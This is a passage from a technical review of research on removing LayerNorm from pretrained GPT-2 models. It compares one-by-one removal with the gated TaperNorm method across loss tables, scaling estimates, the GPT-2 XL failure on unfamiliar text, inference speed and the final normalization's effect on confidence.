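| LN for values (steps) | 68–101 | 116–185 | 318–528 | 434–716 |
| Final LN (step) | 104 | 188 | 534 | 722 |
| Published model (step) | 300 | 500 | 600 | 800 |
| Penalty strength λ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

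All four follow the same pattern. If removal starts at step $t_0$ in a model with $L$ blocks, and the gaps between removals are $g_{\mathrm{MLP}}$, $g_{\mathrm{QK}}$ and $g_{\mathrm{V}}$, the final LN goes at step

$$t_0+L\,(g_{\mathrm{MLP}}+g_{\mathrm{QK}}+g_{\mathrm{V}}).$$

For Small this is $20+12\times(2+2+3)=104$, and for XL it is $50+48\times(4+4+6)=722$. XL has four times as many blocks and gaps twice as long, so going through all the layers takes eight times as long. Spacing out the removals helped against gradients that grow over several steps. This makes sense because a longer gap gives the model more time to settle before the next removal.

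The larger models had far less time to recover after losing their final LN. The published Small model trained for another 196 steps and Medium for 312, but Large trained for only 66 and XL for 78. Both of the larger runs were set to last 1,200 steps, but the published models come from steps 600 and 800.

Some of the spacing between removals was unnecessary. In a few experimental runs, the LN before all the MLPs was removed at once, and so was the LN for the queries and keys. Only the value branches always needed gaps between removals. If this held for XL, it would save more than 370 of the 722 steps, though the value branches would still take nearly 300.

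Even with all these remedies, runs failed. The settings from Small and Medium largely carried over to Large and XL, but the larger models needed a lot of further tuning, which was expensive. Saving checkpoints also helped, because training could go back to one after a failure.

### How the cost grows with model size

The paper's abstract says that the fine-tuning data needed for removal "grows sublinearly with model parameters", and suggests that the method could therefore work on larger models. The post adds that compute "appears to scale exponentially", but cautions that there is too little data to be confident about scaling laws. The figures for the four models are below, with token counts calculated from the batch sizes and step counts in the paper.

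| | Small | Medium | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124M | 355M | 774M | 1.5B |
| Tokens up to final LN removal | 55M | 97M | 276M | 373M |
| Tokens in whole run | 157M | 259M | 310M | 413M |
| GPU-hours, LN-free model | 1.5 | 3.5 | 8 | 26 |
| GPU-hours, vanilla control | 1 | 2.5 | 6.5 | 14 |

From Small to XL, the number of parameters rises 12-fold, but the number of tokens rises only 2.6-fold. If the relationship follows a power law, the number of tokens grows roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.4.

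But the total includes training after the last LN was removed, which took up about two thirds of the run for Small and a tenth for XL. Up to that point, the number of tokens increases 6.8-fold from Small to XL, and the exponent is closer to 0.8. That is still below 1, but from Medium to Large, tokens increase 2.8-fold while parameters increase 2.2-fold.

These figures also depend on hand-chosen schedules. They show that a certain amount of data was enough, but a better schedule might need less. With fixed gaps, the formula above makes the length of the removal phase proportional to the number of blocks. Larger GPT-2 models are wider as well as deeper, so XL has 12 times the parameters of Small but only four times the blocks. Data use will therefore grow more slowly than parameter count unless larger models need much wider gaps. How the gaps must grow is an empirical question, and the published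 runs used only two settings, with gaps of two or three steps for Small and Medium and four or six for Large and XL.

The claim about compute is wrong if "exponentially" has its usual meaning. Under exponential growth, each equal increase in parameters multiplies the GPU-hours by the same factor. From Small to Medium, 231 million extra parameters multiplied the GPU-hours by 2.3. At that rate, the increase of more than 700 million from Large to XL would have multiplied them by at least 14, but the actual factor was 3.25. The post may only mean that the hours more than double with each larger model, but nearly the same is true of the parameters.

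A power law is more plausible. The compute needed for a training step is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, and this product rises about 32-fold from Small to XL. The GPU-hours rose only 17-fold, but the amount of computation done per GPU-hour differed between runs. Large and XL ran on hardware with more memory and without gradient checkpointing, which saves memory by repeating part of the computation.

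Most of the increase in GPU time comes from fine-tuning a larger model, whether or not LN is removed. The vanilla controls trained for the same number of steps, and their time rose from 1 GPU-hour for Small to 14 for XL. Removing LN added about 50% to the time for Small and 86% for XL. These figures cover only the final runs, not the failed runs or the search for good settings.

There is only one published run for each model size, so we can't tell how much the required data would vary between runs. If the two power laws continued to a model with 7 billion parameters, removal would take roughly 0.75 to 1.2 billion tokens, a small fraction of the trillions that developers use to train models of this size. But this estimate assumes that the run stays stable, and we can't tell from four successful runs at what size the remedies stop working.

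### What is known beyond GPT-2

Baroni and colleagues started adapting the method to Pythia, a family of language models that EleutherAI released for research. They changed the code so it could freeze the LN for the queries and keys separately from the LN for the values, and began tuning the settings, but ran out of time. They expected other model families to be fairly straightforward to support, though larger models would require training on several GPUs.

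Baroni and colleagues are more cautious about model size in the conference version of their paper, where they added "Small" to the title, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. In the original abstract, they concluded that LN "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling", while in the new one they say only that LN is not essential for comparable performance in these models. In their April 2026 slides, they still ask whether removal generalizes "beyond GPT-2 XL (and Pythia)".

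The closest thing to a new architecture is the modified model in *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026), which is about the size of GPT-2 Small. It has a different activation function in its MLPs, and its attention heads use sparsemax instead of softmax, so they can give a token exactly zero attention. Fine-tuning ran for 5,000 steps and replaced all 25 normalizations with fixed-scale affine maps one at a time, the last at step 3,400.

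The LN-free version had a loss of 3.206 on OpenWebText, only 0.009 higher than the model it started from. Removal took 1.3 billion tokens, about eight times as many as Baroni and colleagues used for Small. The comparison is with the starting model, not a control that received the same extra training, so removal may have raised the loss by more than 0.009. The result shows that removal does not depend on softmax attention, but it does not show how model size affects removal.

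No published work appears to have removed normalization from a pretrained Llama, Qwen or Gemma model by fine-tuning. These models use RMSNorm, for which the algebra would be much the same. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* removed RMSNorm, but during the original training of models with at most 30 million parameters. Its only experiments on pretrained models used GPT-2. The paper also notes that it did not test the extreme activation outliers that occur in modern language models. Such outliers could be a serious obstacle to using a fixed scale.

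Researchers who work on encrypted inference, where a model processes a user's text without the provider seeing it, have a different reason to replace LN. Its square root and division take a lot of computation on encrypted numbers. *A Survey on Private Transformer Inference* (2024) describes one approach that replaces LN with a learned scale and bias for each coordinate, much like FakeLN without the mean subtraction. Another approach keeps the mean subtraction and drops the scaling, but according to the survey this would leave a model close to random guessing. *AERO* (2024) uses a GPT-2 model without LN for encrypted inference, but trains it from scratch on computer code, so it provides no evidence about removing LN from a pretrained model.

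## How much loss does removal cost?

On ordinary web text, removing every LN layer raised the loss of the four GPT-2 models by 0.01 to 0.07 nats. On more varied text, the increase is harder to state because the LN-free GPT-2 XL failed completely on three of 10,000 test sequences. Baroni and colleagues compared each LN-free model with the original model and a vanilla control.

| Model | OpenWebText | The Pile | The Pile-filtered |
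|---|---|---|---|
| Small, original | 3.1006 | 2.8450 | 2.7899 |
| Small, vanilla control | 3.0126 | 2.8511 | 2.8112 |
| Small, LN-free | 3.0797 | 2.8852 | 2.8757 |
| Medium, original | 2.8145 | 2.5163 | 2.5390 |
| Medium, vanilla control | 2.7390 | 2.5752 | 2.5724 |
| Medium, LN-free | 2.7642 | 2.6579 | 2.6352 |
| Large, original | 2.6623 | 2.5320 | 2.4347 |
| Large, vanilla control | 2.6240 | 2.6233 | 2.5074 |
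| Large, LN-free | 2.6384 | 2.7504 | 2.5159 |
| XL, original | 2.5567 | 2.4436 | 2.3739 |
| XL, vanilla control | 2.4799 | 2.4673 | 2.3821 |
| XL, LN-free | 2.5052 | 130.2197 | 2.3992 |

The OpenWebText losses are averages over 4.5 million held-out tokens, and the others are averages over 10.2 million tokens each. Pile-filtered is a set of 10,000 sequences from The Pile that contain only tokens found in OpenWebText. Baroni and colleagues compared a million sequences from each dataset, listed the tokens that appeared only in The Pile, and discarded every sequence containing one. The most frequent of these tokens were tabs, double line breaks, non-breaking spaces and carriage returns.

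### Which model to compare with

Fine-tuning changes the loss even when LN stays in place. At every model size, it lowered the controls' loss on OpenWebText by 0.04 to 0.09 nats and raised it on both versions of The Pile. The LN-free models beat the originals on OpenWebText by 0.02 to 0.05 nats only because they had trained on that dataset. On The Pile-filtered, comparing the LN-free models with the originals overstates how much removing LN raises the loss, because fine-tuning raises it anyway.

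Baroni and colleagues reported each gap relative to the best model of that size on that dataset, which is the control on OpenWebText and the original on both versions of The Pile. The next table shows every gap relative to the control instead, and its last column shows the published gap for The Pile-filtered.

| | OpenWebText | The Pile | The Pile-filtered | The Pile-filtered, as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
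| Small | 0.067 | 0.034 | 0.065 | 0.086 |
| Medium | 0.025 | 0.083 | 0.063 | 0.096 |
| Large | 0.014 | 0.127 | 0.009 | 0.081 |
| XL | 0.025 | 127.752 | 0.017 | 0.025 |

Correcting for the control matters most for GPT-2 Large. Of its published gap of 0.081 nats on The Pile-filtered, 0.073 also appears in the control, so removing LN accounts for only 0.009. Measured against the controls, the penalty on this dataset is 0.009 to 0.065 nats, compared with the 0.03 to 0.1 that Baroni and colleagues give. The LN-free models assign the correct next token a probability 1% to 6% lower than their controls do, as a geometric mean. So on familiar kinds of text, the claim that the penalty is small is better supported than the published gaps suggest.

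The control is an imperfect match because it trained without the auxiliary loss, so the measured effect of removing LN includes any harm from that loss. For a researcher who wants to use an LN-free model in place of the released GPT-2, the total difference between the two still matters, whatever its cause.

### Does the penalty shrink with size?

GPT-2 Large and XL have smaller loss gaps than GPT-2 Small on OpenWebText and The Pile-filtered, but the gap doesn't shrink steadily with model size. On both datasets it is larger for XL than for Large. Medium's gap is much smaller than Small's on OpenWebText but barely smaller on The Pile-filtered.

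The figure for Small also depends on how the removal was done. Apart from the abrupt v1, Heimersheim's schedules left loss gaps of 0.025 to 0.040 on OpenWebText, compared with 0.067 for the faster schedule of Baroni and colleagues. If we use 0.025 for Small, the gaps for Medium and XL are no smaller. The learning rate, the spacing of the removals and the strength of the auxiliary loss also changed with model size, and there was only one run per size.

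Baroni and colleagues evaluated XL a second time, on 1,000 sequences of up to 512 tokens from The Pile-filtered. The loss was 2.540 for the control and 2.568 for the LN-free model, a gap of 0.028, compared with 0.017 on the full dataset. The control also did slightly better than the original in this test, but slightly worse on the full dataset. Differences of about 0.01 nats evidently depend on the choice and length of the sequences, so the apparent rise in the gap from Large to XL may mean little.

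Increasing model size also reduces loss by less when models are already large, so a fixed loss increase in nats cancels more of the gain from scaling. On OpenWebText, the Medium control's loss is 0.274 nats lower than the Small control's, and removing LN from Small raises its loss by about a quarter of that gap. The XL control's loss is 0.144 nats lower than the Large control's, and removing LN from XL raises its loss by a little under a fifth of that gap. By this measure, removal harms XL only modestly less than Small.

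On the unfiltered Pile, the gap grows with every step in size.

### How GPT-2 XL broke down

The LN-free XL's average loss of 130.2 is far worse than the 10.8 of a uniform guess, so it cannot be typical of the model. The median loss per token on The Pile was 1.09, compared with 1.01 for the original. For 99.9% of tokens, the loss was between about 0 and 49, while the original's range ended at 43.

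Baroni and colleagues traced the average loss of 130 nats to three sequences of 1,024 tokens each, which make up about 0.03% of the test set. The tokens in those sequences must have had a mean loss of more than 400,000 nats to raise the average that much, and the highest individual losses reached about 5 million.

Of the three sequences, one is a court opinion with a form feed (a page-break character) near the start, another is Go source code indented with tabs, and the third is a software licence followed by C++ code, also with tabs. OpenWebText contains neither tabs nor form feeds, so the model was not fine-tuned on either.

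In the token-by-token losses that Baroni and colleagues printed, most of the damage occurs well after the unfamiliar character. In the Go file, the first tab has a loss of 51 nats, and the tokens just after it have losses of 9 to 15. Roughly a hundred tokens later, in the middle of the ordinary line "func init()", the loss jumps from 11 to about 600,000 between one token and the next. Every token printed after that has a loss above 6,000, including full stops and line breaks. The court opinion is similar, with a loss of 54 at the form feed, a long stretch of ordinary losses, and then losses in the hundreds and thousands.

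Unfamiliar tokens alone don't cause the breakdown either. The million sequences from The Pile contained 4.26 million tabs, or about four per sequence, so the test set probably contained around 40,000, yet only three sequences failed. Baroni and colleagues attribute the failures to particular tokens and combinations of tokens that were missing from the training data, but it is unknown what makes a combination harmful.

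### Why a fixed scale allows such losses

A working final normalization puts a ceiling on the loss. Before the gain and bias, LN always outputs a vector of length $\sqrt H$, where $H$ is the number of coordinates, apart from the effect of $\epsilon$. Let $u_j$ be the unembedding vector of token $j$ with the gain folded in, let $y$ be the correct token, and let $V$ be the size of the vocabulary. Leaving out the bias, which adds only a constant to each logit, the loss satisfies

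$$\text{loss}\;\le\;\ln V+\sqrt H\,\max_j\lVert u_j-u_y\rVert .$$

Nothing on the right depends on the input, apart from which token is correct. However badly the earlier layers go wrong, they can only choose the direction of the final vector, and its length stays the same. With a fixed scale, the bound becomes

$$\text{loss}\;\le\;\ln V+\frac{\sigma(x)}{\bar\sigma}\,\sqrt H\,\max_j\lVert u_j-u_y\rVert ,$$

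and $\sigma(x)$ can be as large as the earlier layers make it. A loss of 500,000 requires some wrong token's logit to exceed the correct one's by almost 500,000. If a confident mistake costs 50 nats at the usual scale, the final vector would have to be about 10,000 times too long to produce such a loss.

The algebra shows that these losses are possible with a fixed scale. We can only infer how the vector grew so long, because Baroni and colleagues published the losses for the three sequences but not the internal vectors.

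The most likely explanation is that errors in scale multiply from block to block, because no working LN layer is left to cancel them. An oversized vector also pushes the MLP's neurons into the range where their output grows in proportion to their input. If an unfamiliar vector made each block enlarge the residual stream by 20%, the stream would be about nine times too large after the 12 blocks of GPT-2 Small and about 6,300 times too large after the 48 blocks of XL. This would also explain why the worst failure occurred in the deepest model.

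Attention could then spread the damage to the rest of the sequence through the oversized value vectors. This fits the losses in the Go file, which jump at one token and stay high afterward.

Fine-tuning would prevent such growth only for the kinds of text it includes, because the cross-entropy and auxiliary losses penalize overly large vectors only for combinations of tokens that come up in training. The failure is not inevitable, though. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* reports a loss of 2.65 on The Pile for an XL model after a different procedure removed all its LN layers.

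### What the filter hides

Filtering the test set gives a more stable estimate of how much removing LN raises the loss on ordinary text. A few odd sequences can evidently distort the average, even for models with LN. Among the original models, Large does slightly worse than Medium on the unfiltered Pile, but on The Pile-filtered the loss falls with each increase in size.

But the filter removes the inputs on which a fixed scale is most likely to fail. It excludes code indented with tabs, documents with page breaks, and files with carriage returns. Baroni and colleagues also chose the filter after seeing where the losses were high. The result for XL on The Pile-filtered therefore doesn't show how safe the model is on text outside its fine-tuning data.

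GPT-2 Large may have a milder form of the same problem. Its gap is 0.127 on the unfiltered Pile and 0.009 on the filtered version. A single sequence with an average loss of about 1,200 nats per token, similar to XL's losses late in the court opinion, would produce the difference, but so would slightly higher losses across thousands of sequences. The published averages don't show which happened, and Baroni and colleagues give medians and ranges only for XL.

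For Small, the filter has the opposite effect and nearly doubles the gap, from 0.034 to 0.065. No one seems to have explained why.

### Longer fine-tuning does not close the gap

The gap in loss between the LN-free models and their controls stayed about the same throughout fine-tuning, although Baroni and colleagues had expected it to close with longer training. They concluded that LN provides a small but lasting benefit that further fine-tuning cannot replace.

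The loss gap between the LN-free models and their controls might come from a group of neurons in the last MLP that use the final LN to make predictions more or less certain. Removing LN disables these "confidence neurons" and leaves the models overconfident. To test whether this explains the gap, Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of the three strongest confidence neurons in the Small control with their averages. The control's predictions became about as certain as the LN-free model's, but the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06 nats. The whole gap for Small is about 0.065 nats on The Pile-filtered, so disabling these three neurons seems to explain very little of it.

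Baroni and colleagues also suggest that attention layers and MLPs now receive inputs whose size varies more, which could make their contributions less reliable throughout the network. They did not test this.

The removal procedure could also contribute to the gap. Each removal disturbs weights that took far longer to train than the fine-tuning lasts, and the learning rate is already falling while the model recovers. The longest runs in the published settings were 1,200 steps (about 0.6 billion tokens). A gap that holds steady for that long might still close over many billions of tokens, or under a different schedule. With the gated method, a fully LN-free GPT-2 Large reached a loss on OpenWebText 0.001 nats below that of the same vanilla control. This is only one run, but it makes a lasting benefit from LN itself less certain, at least for Large.

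### What the tests leave out

Almost all of this evidence is cross-entropy loss, which averages over every token and can hide a change in a particular ability. Heimersheim's HellaSwag scores for GPT-2 Small are too noisy to show whether such a change occurred. The 2025 paper by Baroni and colleagues relies on loss and measures of confidence, but their 2026 conference slides include an evaluation on standard benchmarks.

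Experiments on GPT-2 can't show much about how removal affects long contexts, because the model's context window is only 1,024 tokens. Even within that limit, the published losses are not broken down by position, so they don't show whether errors build up towards the end of a sequence.

The more serious omission is that the 2025 paper includes no deliberate search for unusual inputs that might cause a breakdown, for instance with random tokens, long repetitions or languages other than English. XL's breakdown came to light because The Pile happened to contain three sequences that triggered it, too few to estimate how often it would happen on other text.

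## Can all the layers be faded out at once?

GPT-2 can lose all its LN layers together if they fade out gradually. In *Gated Removal of Normalization in Transformers Enables Stable Training and Efficient Inference*, Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) replaced the long series of separate removals with a single gate, a number that turns down the normalization in every layer at the same time. (They later revised the paper as *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*.) Their method, TaperNorm, gave losses close to those of one-by-one removal at all four GPT-2 sizes, and its XL models did not break down on The Pile.

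### One gate for every layer

A TaperNorm layer computes a normalized version of its input and a fixed-scale version, then mixes the two. The variant for GPT-2 is

$$\mathrm{TaperLN}(x;g)=\beta+g\,\gamma\odot\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma(x)}+(1-g)\,c\,\tilde\gamma\odot(x-\mu).$$

The gate $g$ lies between 0 and 1 and has the same value for every token and every tapered layer. Each layer has its own constant $c$ and a second gain $\tilde\gamma$. The formula is ordinary LN at $g=1$. At $g=0$ it no longer divides by $\sigma(x)$ and becomes a FakeLN layer with the fixed scale $1/c$, which can be folded into the next layer's weights.

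In GPT-2 Small, the gate stays at 1 for the first 25 steps. The model trains normally during this time, while each layer keeps running averages of the two quantities that determine $c$. Every new batch has a weight of 0.1 in these averages, so they mostly reflect the last twenty steps or so. At step 25 each layer computes $c$, freezes it, and copies $\gamma$ into $\tilde\gamma$. The gate then falls to 0 by step 100 along half a cosine wave,

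$$g(k)=\tfrac12\left[1+\cos\!\left(\pi\,\frac{k-25}{75}\right)\right],$$

where $k$ is the training step. The model trains without any contribution from the normalized branch until step 300. The cosine makes the gate move slowly at both ends, and even in the middle it falls by only about 0.02 per step.

The copying step gives the fixed-scale branch a sensible starting point. The gradient for $\tilde\gamma$ is proportional to $1-g$, so $\tilde\gamma$ cannot be trained while the gate is at 1. After the copy, both gains keep training, and $\gamma$ has less effect as $g$ falls.

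The gate falls between steps 20 and 200 in Medium, 30 and 500 in Large, and 50 and 700 in XL. Kanavalau and colleagues chose these windows to roughly match the steps at which Baroni and colleagues removed their first LN layer and reached their first LN-free model. They also kept the same total number of steps, so their experiments do not show that a gate needs less training. A gate does involve fewer decisions, since it has only a start and an end to choose, while one-by-one removal requires an order and three gap lengths.

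The runs also used an auxiliary loss that pulls each token's σ before the final normalization toward a target that stays fixed once the gate starts to fall.

### Fitting the constant

When the gate starts to fall, the two branches should agree as closely as possible, so that mixing them disturbs the model as little as possible. Write $b=\gamma\odot(x-\mu)$ for the centred vector after the gain. At the moment of the copy, the normalized branch gives $b/\sigma$ and the fixed-scale branch gives $c\,b$. Their mean squared difference over all tokens is

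$$J(c)=\mathbb{E}\left\|\frac{b}{\sigma}-c\,b\right\|^2=\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\|b\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right]-2c\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\|b\|^2}{\sigma}\right]+c^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|b\|^2\big].$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $c$ to zero gives the least-squares value,

$$c=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\|b\|^2/\sigma\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|b\|^2\big]}.$$

The numerator and denominator are the two quantities each layer tracks before the gate moves. Their ratio is an average of $1/\sigma$ weighted by the squared length of each token's vector. For their constant, Baroni and colleagues instead divided by the plain average of $\sigma$.

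Suppose half the tokens have a σ of 1, the other half have a σ of 10, and all gains are 1. Then $\|b\|^2$ is proportional to $\sigma^2$, and the formula reduces to the average of σ divided by the average of σ². These averages are 5.5 and 50.5, so $c=5.5/50.5\approx0.109$. One over the average σ would be $1/5.5\approx0.182$. LN would give both tokens an output with a scale of 1, and the fixed-scale branch gives them the following:

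| | Least squares, c = 0.109 | One over the average, c = 0.182 |
|---|---|---|
| Token with σ = 1 | 0.109 | 0.182 |
| Token with σ = 10 | 1.089 | 1.818 |
| Mean squared error | 0.40 | 0.67 |

The least-squares fit makes the large token's output almost correct but leaves the small token's at about a ninth of its proper size. Raising $c$ by 0.01 changes the small token's output by 0.01 and the large token's by 0.1. Because the errors are squared, this tenfold difference gives the large token 100 times the weight in the fit.

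Real tokens at a given layer have much more similar σ, apart from the first. If the first token's σ is ten times that of the other 1,023, the least-squares constant makes the ordinary tokens about 8% too small, compared with 1% for the plain average. The least-squares constant therefore fits nearly every token worse, but making vectors too small is probably safer than making them too large. The error also need not last, because $\tilde\gamma$ keeps training and can correct it.

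### Why a gate works when a sudden switch fails

Heimersheim found that freezing every scale at once irreparably broke GPT-2 Small. Moving the gate from 1 to 0 in one step would be nearly the same experiment. The mixture formula may explain why spreading the change over 75 steps makes such a difference.

As long as $\tilde\gamma$ equals $\gamma$, a TaperNorm layer gives the LN output (leaving aside the bias) multiplied by

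$$g+(1-g)\,c\,\sigma(x).$$

For the first token in the layer described above, $c\,\sigma(x)$ is about 9.2, so a sudden switch would multiply that token's input by about 9.2 in one step. With tapering, the factor is only $0.9+0.1\times9.2\approx1.8$ when the gate has fallen to 0.9. Small reaches this point after about 15 steps of tapering and XL after about 133. During those steps, the weights can adapt and the auxiliary loss can shrink the oversized token.

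A partly closed gate also still corrects errors. Suppose an error in an earlier block doubles a vector whose $c\,\sigma(x)$ should be 1. At $g=0.9$ the next component's input is $0.9+0.1\times2=1.1$ times the proper size, so the layer has removed nine tenths of the error. Closing the gates together weakens this correction slightly in every layer, instead of removing it completely from one layer at a time.

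The gate's success also suggests that an old constant may do little harm if the layer comes to depend on it slowly, even though Baroni and colleagues blamed their failed runs on the mismatch between frozen and actual σ. In the gated XL run, each layer's $c$ dates from step 50, but the layer does not rely on it completely until step 700. By their reasoning, $c$ should be badly out of date by then. But $\tilde\gamma$ has had 650 steps to compensate, and the auxiliary loss discourages the scale from drifting.

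### The difficulty with the value branches

The gate removes normalization from all the value branches together. This seems to conflict with Baroni and colleagues' finding that the value branches, unlike the MLPs or the queries and keys, always needed gaps between removals.

The two results are consistent if the change to the value branches has to be gradual but can happen in all layers at once. In the one-by-one schedule for XL, the value removals take 282 steps, and each removal is made all at once. The gate spreads the same change over 650 steps, so a first token with an oversized value vector adds only a little extra to the residual stream at first.

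Heimersheim's v2 run provides some support for this, since it recovered after losing the LN on all 12 value branches in one step. The special constants for first and end-of-text tokens were still in place at that point, whereas the value branches in Baroni and colleagues' runs faced the full mismatch when they switched. Simultaneous removal seems possible when something else reduces the mismatch.

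Heimersheim's v1 run may not have removed every internal LN layer at once, although all of them are listed at step 50. According to the post that preceded the paper, *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* (2024), Heimersheim interrupted the run by hand and resumed it whenever the loss had come down enough. The post also reports that changing too much at once could send the loss to around 8, after which the model usually did not recover.

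Applying the gate to the value branches alone, or shortening its window until training fails, would test its effect directly. Nobody appears to have published either experiment. The GPT-2 runs changed the constant and the auxiliary loss as well as the schedule, so the gate may not be the only reason they worked.

### Internal layers only, or all of them?

Kanavalau and colleagues tapered each GPT-2 model in two ways. The internal-only version removes the LN layers inside the blocks, which are 24 of the 25 in Small and 96 of the 97 in XL, and keeps the final one. The complete version also tapers the final one, leaving no LN layers.

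The next table gives each model's loss minus the vanilla control's, so a negative number means the model did better than the control. "One by one" refers to the LN-free models that Baroni and colleagues released.

| | OpenWebText | The Pile | The Pile-filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, one by one | 0.067 | 0.034 | 0.065 |
| Small, gate, internal only | 0.046 | −0.013 | 0.026 |
| Small, gate, all layers | 0.056 | −0.019 | 0.030 |
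| Medium, one by one | 0.025 | 0.083 | 0.063 |
| Medium, gate, internal only | 0.016 | 0.019 | 0.021 |
| Medium, gate, all layers | 0.033 | 0.050 | 0.047 |
| Large, one by one | 0.014 | 0.127 | 0.009 |
| Large, gate, internal only | 0.004 | 0.163 | −0.016 |
| Large, gate, all layers | −0.001 | 0.031 | −0.026 |
| XL, one by one | 0.025 | 127.752 | 0.017 |
| XL, gate, internal only | 0.035 | 0.063 | 0.002 |
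| XL, gate, all layers | 0.051 | 0.183 | 0.018 |

The fair comparison is between one-by-one removal and the complete taper, since both remove every LN. The complete taper has the lower loss in nine of the twelve comparisons. One-by-one removal does better on OpenWebText for Medium and XL, and on The Pile-filtered for XL, where the difference is less than 0.001 nats. The internal-only models do better than the one-by-one models in ten comparisons, but they still have a working final normalization, which helps them.

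Keeping that last layer usually lowers the loss. The internal-only taper has a lower loss than the complete taper on all three datasets for Medium and XL, and on two of three for Small. For Large, however, the complete taper is better on all three. With only one run per setting, this could easily be chance.

The Large models' lead over their control on The Pile-filtered may only mean that the gated run damaged Large less than the control run did. Ordinary fine-tuning had made Large unusually bad at this dataset, and the complete taper's loss of 2.481 is still worse than the original model's 2.435. The controls come from Baroni and colleagues, so these gaps also include the effect of any differences in how the two groups trained their models.

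The most striking difference is for XL on the unfiltered Pile, where the loss is 2.53 with the internal-only taper, 2.65 with the complete taper, and 130 with one-by-one removal. The internal-only model's loss cannot grow this large because the model keeps its final normalization, which bounds the loss.

The complete taper has no such ceiling, so its average loss of 2.65 is more informative, but it does not rule out every extreme failure. A single token with a loss of 5 million nats, like the worst in the one-by-one model, would raise the average by 0.49, which is more than the whole gap of 0.18 to the control. A token with a loss of one million nats would add only 0.10 and could go unnoticed. The gap is also ten times as large as on The Pile-filtered, so unfamiliar characters probably still raise the loss somewhat.

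The internal-only Large model has a similar problem. Its gap is 0.163 on The Pile, although it beats the control on the filtered version. If the ceiling is about 50 nats per token, more than 30 of the 10,000 sequences would have to fail from beginning to end to produce this gap, so one or two strange documents could not explain it. Kanavalau and colleagues list robustness to unfamiliar text as an open question.

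The paper calls tapering only the internal normalization layers its most stable setting and recommends it for faster inference, since tapering the final normalization layer as well saves little extra time. The complete taper is for researchers who need a model with no normalization.

### How much faster is the folded model?

Kanavalau and colleagues measured speed on a model of about 30 million parameters that they had trained on TinyStories. It had eight blocks and used RMSNorm instead of LN. They tapered the internal normalization layers, then timed text generation on a single H100 GPU. The model generated one token at a time and cached the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, as language models normally do.

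With a batch size of 1 and a prompt of 128 tokens, the original model with RMSNorm generated 336 tokens per second. The tapered model generated 383 when it still applied its fixed scales as separate operations and 397 after folding. Across the four combinations of batch size (1 or 4) and prompt length (128 or 256 tokens), the folded model was 1.15 to 1.18 times as fast as the original. Most of the gain came from no longer computing statistics for each token, and folding added about 4%.

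The gain would probably be smaller in a large model. At 336 tokens per second, each token takes about 3 milliseconds, but an H100 can read the model's roughly 60 megabytes of weights from memory in about 0.02 milliseconds. Nearly all the time must therefore go to the overhead of starting many small operations, and removing 16 normalizations removes some of them. Generating four sequences together took only 7% longer per step than generating one, which also suggests that arithmetic was not the bottleneck. In a model with billions of parameters, the matrix multiplications take much longer, so normalization accounts for a smaller share of the time.

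The paper's first version reported speedups of up to 1.22 times, measured without stored keys and values. Kanavalau and colleagues warn that their figures apply only to the model size, hardware, software, batch sizes and prompt lengths they tested. They did not time any of the GPT-2 models. In *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour*, Heimersheim had expected only a very small speedup, probably not worth the increase in loss.

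## Why is the final normalization different, and what happens to confidence?

The final LN sets the length of the vector that the unembedding converts into logits, and this length determines how certain the model's predictions are. Its output goes only to the unembedding, while every other LN feeds a component whose output returns to the residual stream, where later layers can still correct it. Kanavalau and colleagues argue that the final LN therefore anchors scale during training, and that a model trained without it needs a substitute.

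### How length affects the loss

When a fixed scale replaces σ in the final LN, doubling the vector that enters it doubles every logit, apart from a constant that the bias adds. The tokens keep their ranking, but the most likely token becomes more probable. For example, three tokens with logits (2, 1, 0) have probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Doubling the logits to (4, 2, 0) changes the probabilities to 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016.

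Whether this helps depends on which token actually comes next:

| Correct token | Loss at (2, 1, 0) | Loss at (4, 2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.408 | 0.143 |
| Second | 1.408 | 2.143 |
| Third | 2.408 | 4.143 |

Doubling the vector lowers the loss by 0.265 nats if the model's highest-ranked token is correct and raises it by 1.735 nats if the lowest-ranked token is correct. With a working final LN, doubling would not change the loss, because σ would double too.

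Kanavalau and colleagues prove three results about this length. Here $x$ is one token's vector just before the final LN, and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss at that token.

### With a final LN, lengthening the vector gains nothing

LN gives the same output for $\alpha x$ as for $x$, for any positive number $\alpha$ (leaving aside the tiny constant $\epsilon$). The logits and the loss therefore stay the same as $\alpha$ varies, so the derivative with respect to $\alpha$ is zero. By the chain rule, this derivative at $\alpha=1$ is

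$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,\ell(\alpha x)\Big|_{\alpha=1}=x\cdot\nabla\ell(x)=0.$$

The gradient is therefore perpendicular to $x$. A training step of size $\eta$ moves $x$ to $x-\eta\nabla\ell$ and changes its squared length by

$$-2\eta\,x\cdot\nabla\ell+\eta^2\lVert\nabla\ell\rVert^2.$$

The first term is zero, and the second is negligible when the step is small. The same proof works for RMSNorm and for any loss that depends only on the logits.

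The final LN prevents a model from changing its loss by scaling the vector before the division by σ. The model can still become more certain, because training can enlarge the gain and the unembedding matrix, which both act after the division.

### Without it, a correct favourite rewards length

Now let the logits be a linear function of $x$, so that $\alpha x$ gives the logits $\alpha z$. If $y$ is the correct token and $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$, the loss and its derivative are

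$$\ell=\ln\sum_i e^{\alpha z_i}-\alpha z_y, \qquad \frac{d\ell}{d\alpha}\Big|_{\alpha=1}=\sum_i p_i z_i-z_y.$$

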